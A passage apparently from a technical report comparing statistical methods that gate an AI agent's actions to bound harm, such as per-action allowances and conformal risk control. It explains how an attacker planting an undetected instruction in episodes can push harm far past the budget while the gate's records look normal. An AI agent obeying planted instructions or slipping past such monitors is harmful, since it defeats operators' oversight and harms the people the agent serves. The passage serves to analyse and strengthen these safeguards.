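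### Compared with charging each action

| Method | What it limits | Main assumption | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for each action | Chance of any harm in an episode | Every allowance is a true upper bound, given the history | In every episode, whatever the agent chooses |
| CARB | Share of episodes with recorded harm | New episodes resemble the logged ones | On average over sets of logs and new episodes |
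| Li's union bound | Chance that any stage fails | New inputs resemble those used to calibrate each stage | On average over calibrations and new inputs |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Share of released answers that the checker flags | Riskier scores mean more flags, and drift is limited | At every moment with high probability, plus a margin |

An average can hide a group of episodes in which the gate gives no protection. Suppose 4% of logged episodes contain a planted instruction that always leads to harm and never raises a risk score, and the rest are harmless. With enough logs, a gate that never stops anything meets a 5% budget. If an attacker then plants the instruction in half of all episodes, the harm rate rises to 50%. A valid allowance would prevent this, because it must reflect the danger of acting after the agent has read the instruction. But a gate that doesn't recognise the instruction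 would set the allowance too low, and its ledger would look normal.

The choice of logs adds another risk, because an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too loose, and the operator then uses it in every later episode. With 492 logged episodes and a harm rate near 5%, chance alone shifts the measured rate by about one percentage point.

An operator could combine the approaches by using an agent's running total of allowances as the risk score and setting the cut-off with conformal risk control. Yu and colleagues' theorem would apply, because the total depends only on the history and the proposed action. If the allowances were too low, the share of harmful episodes would still stay within the budget on average, as long as new episodes resembled the logged ones. If the allowances were valid, the cut-off would also limit the chance of harm in each episode, even after the environment changed.
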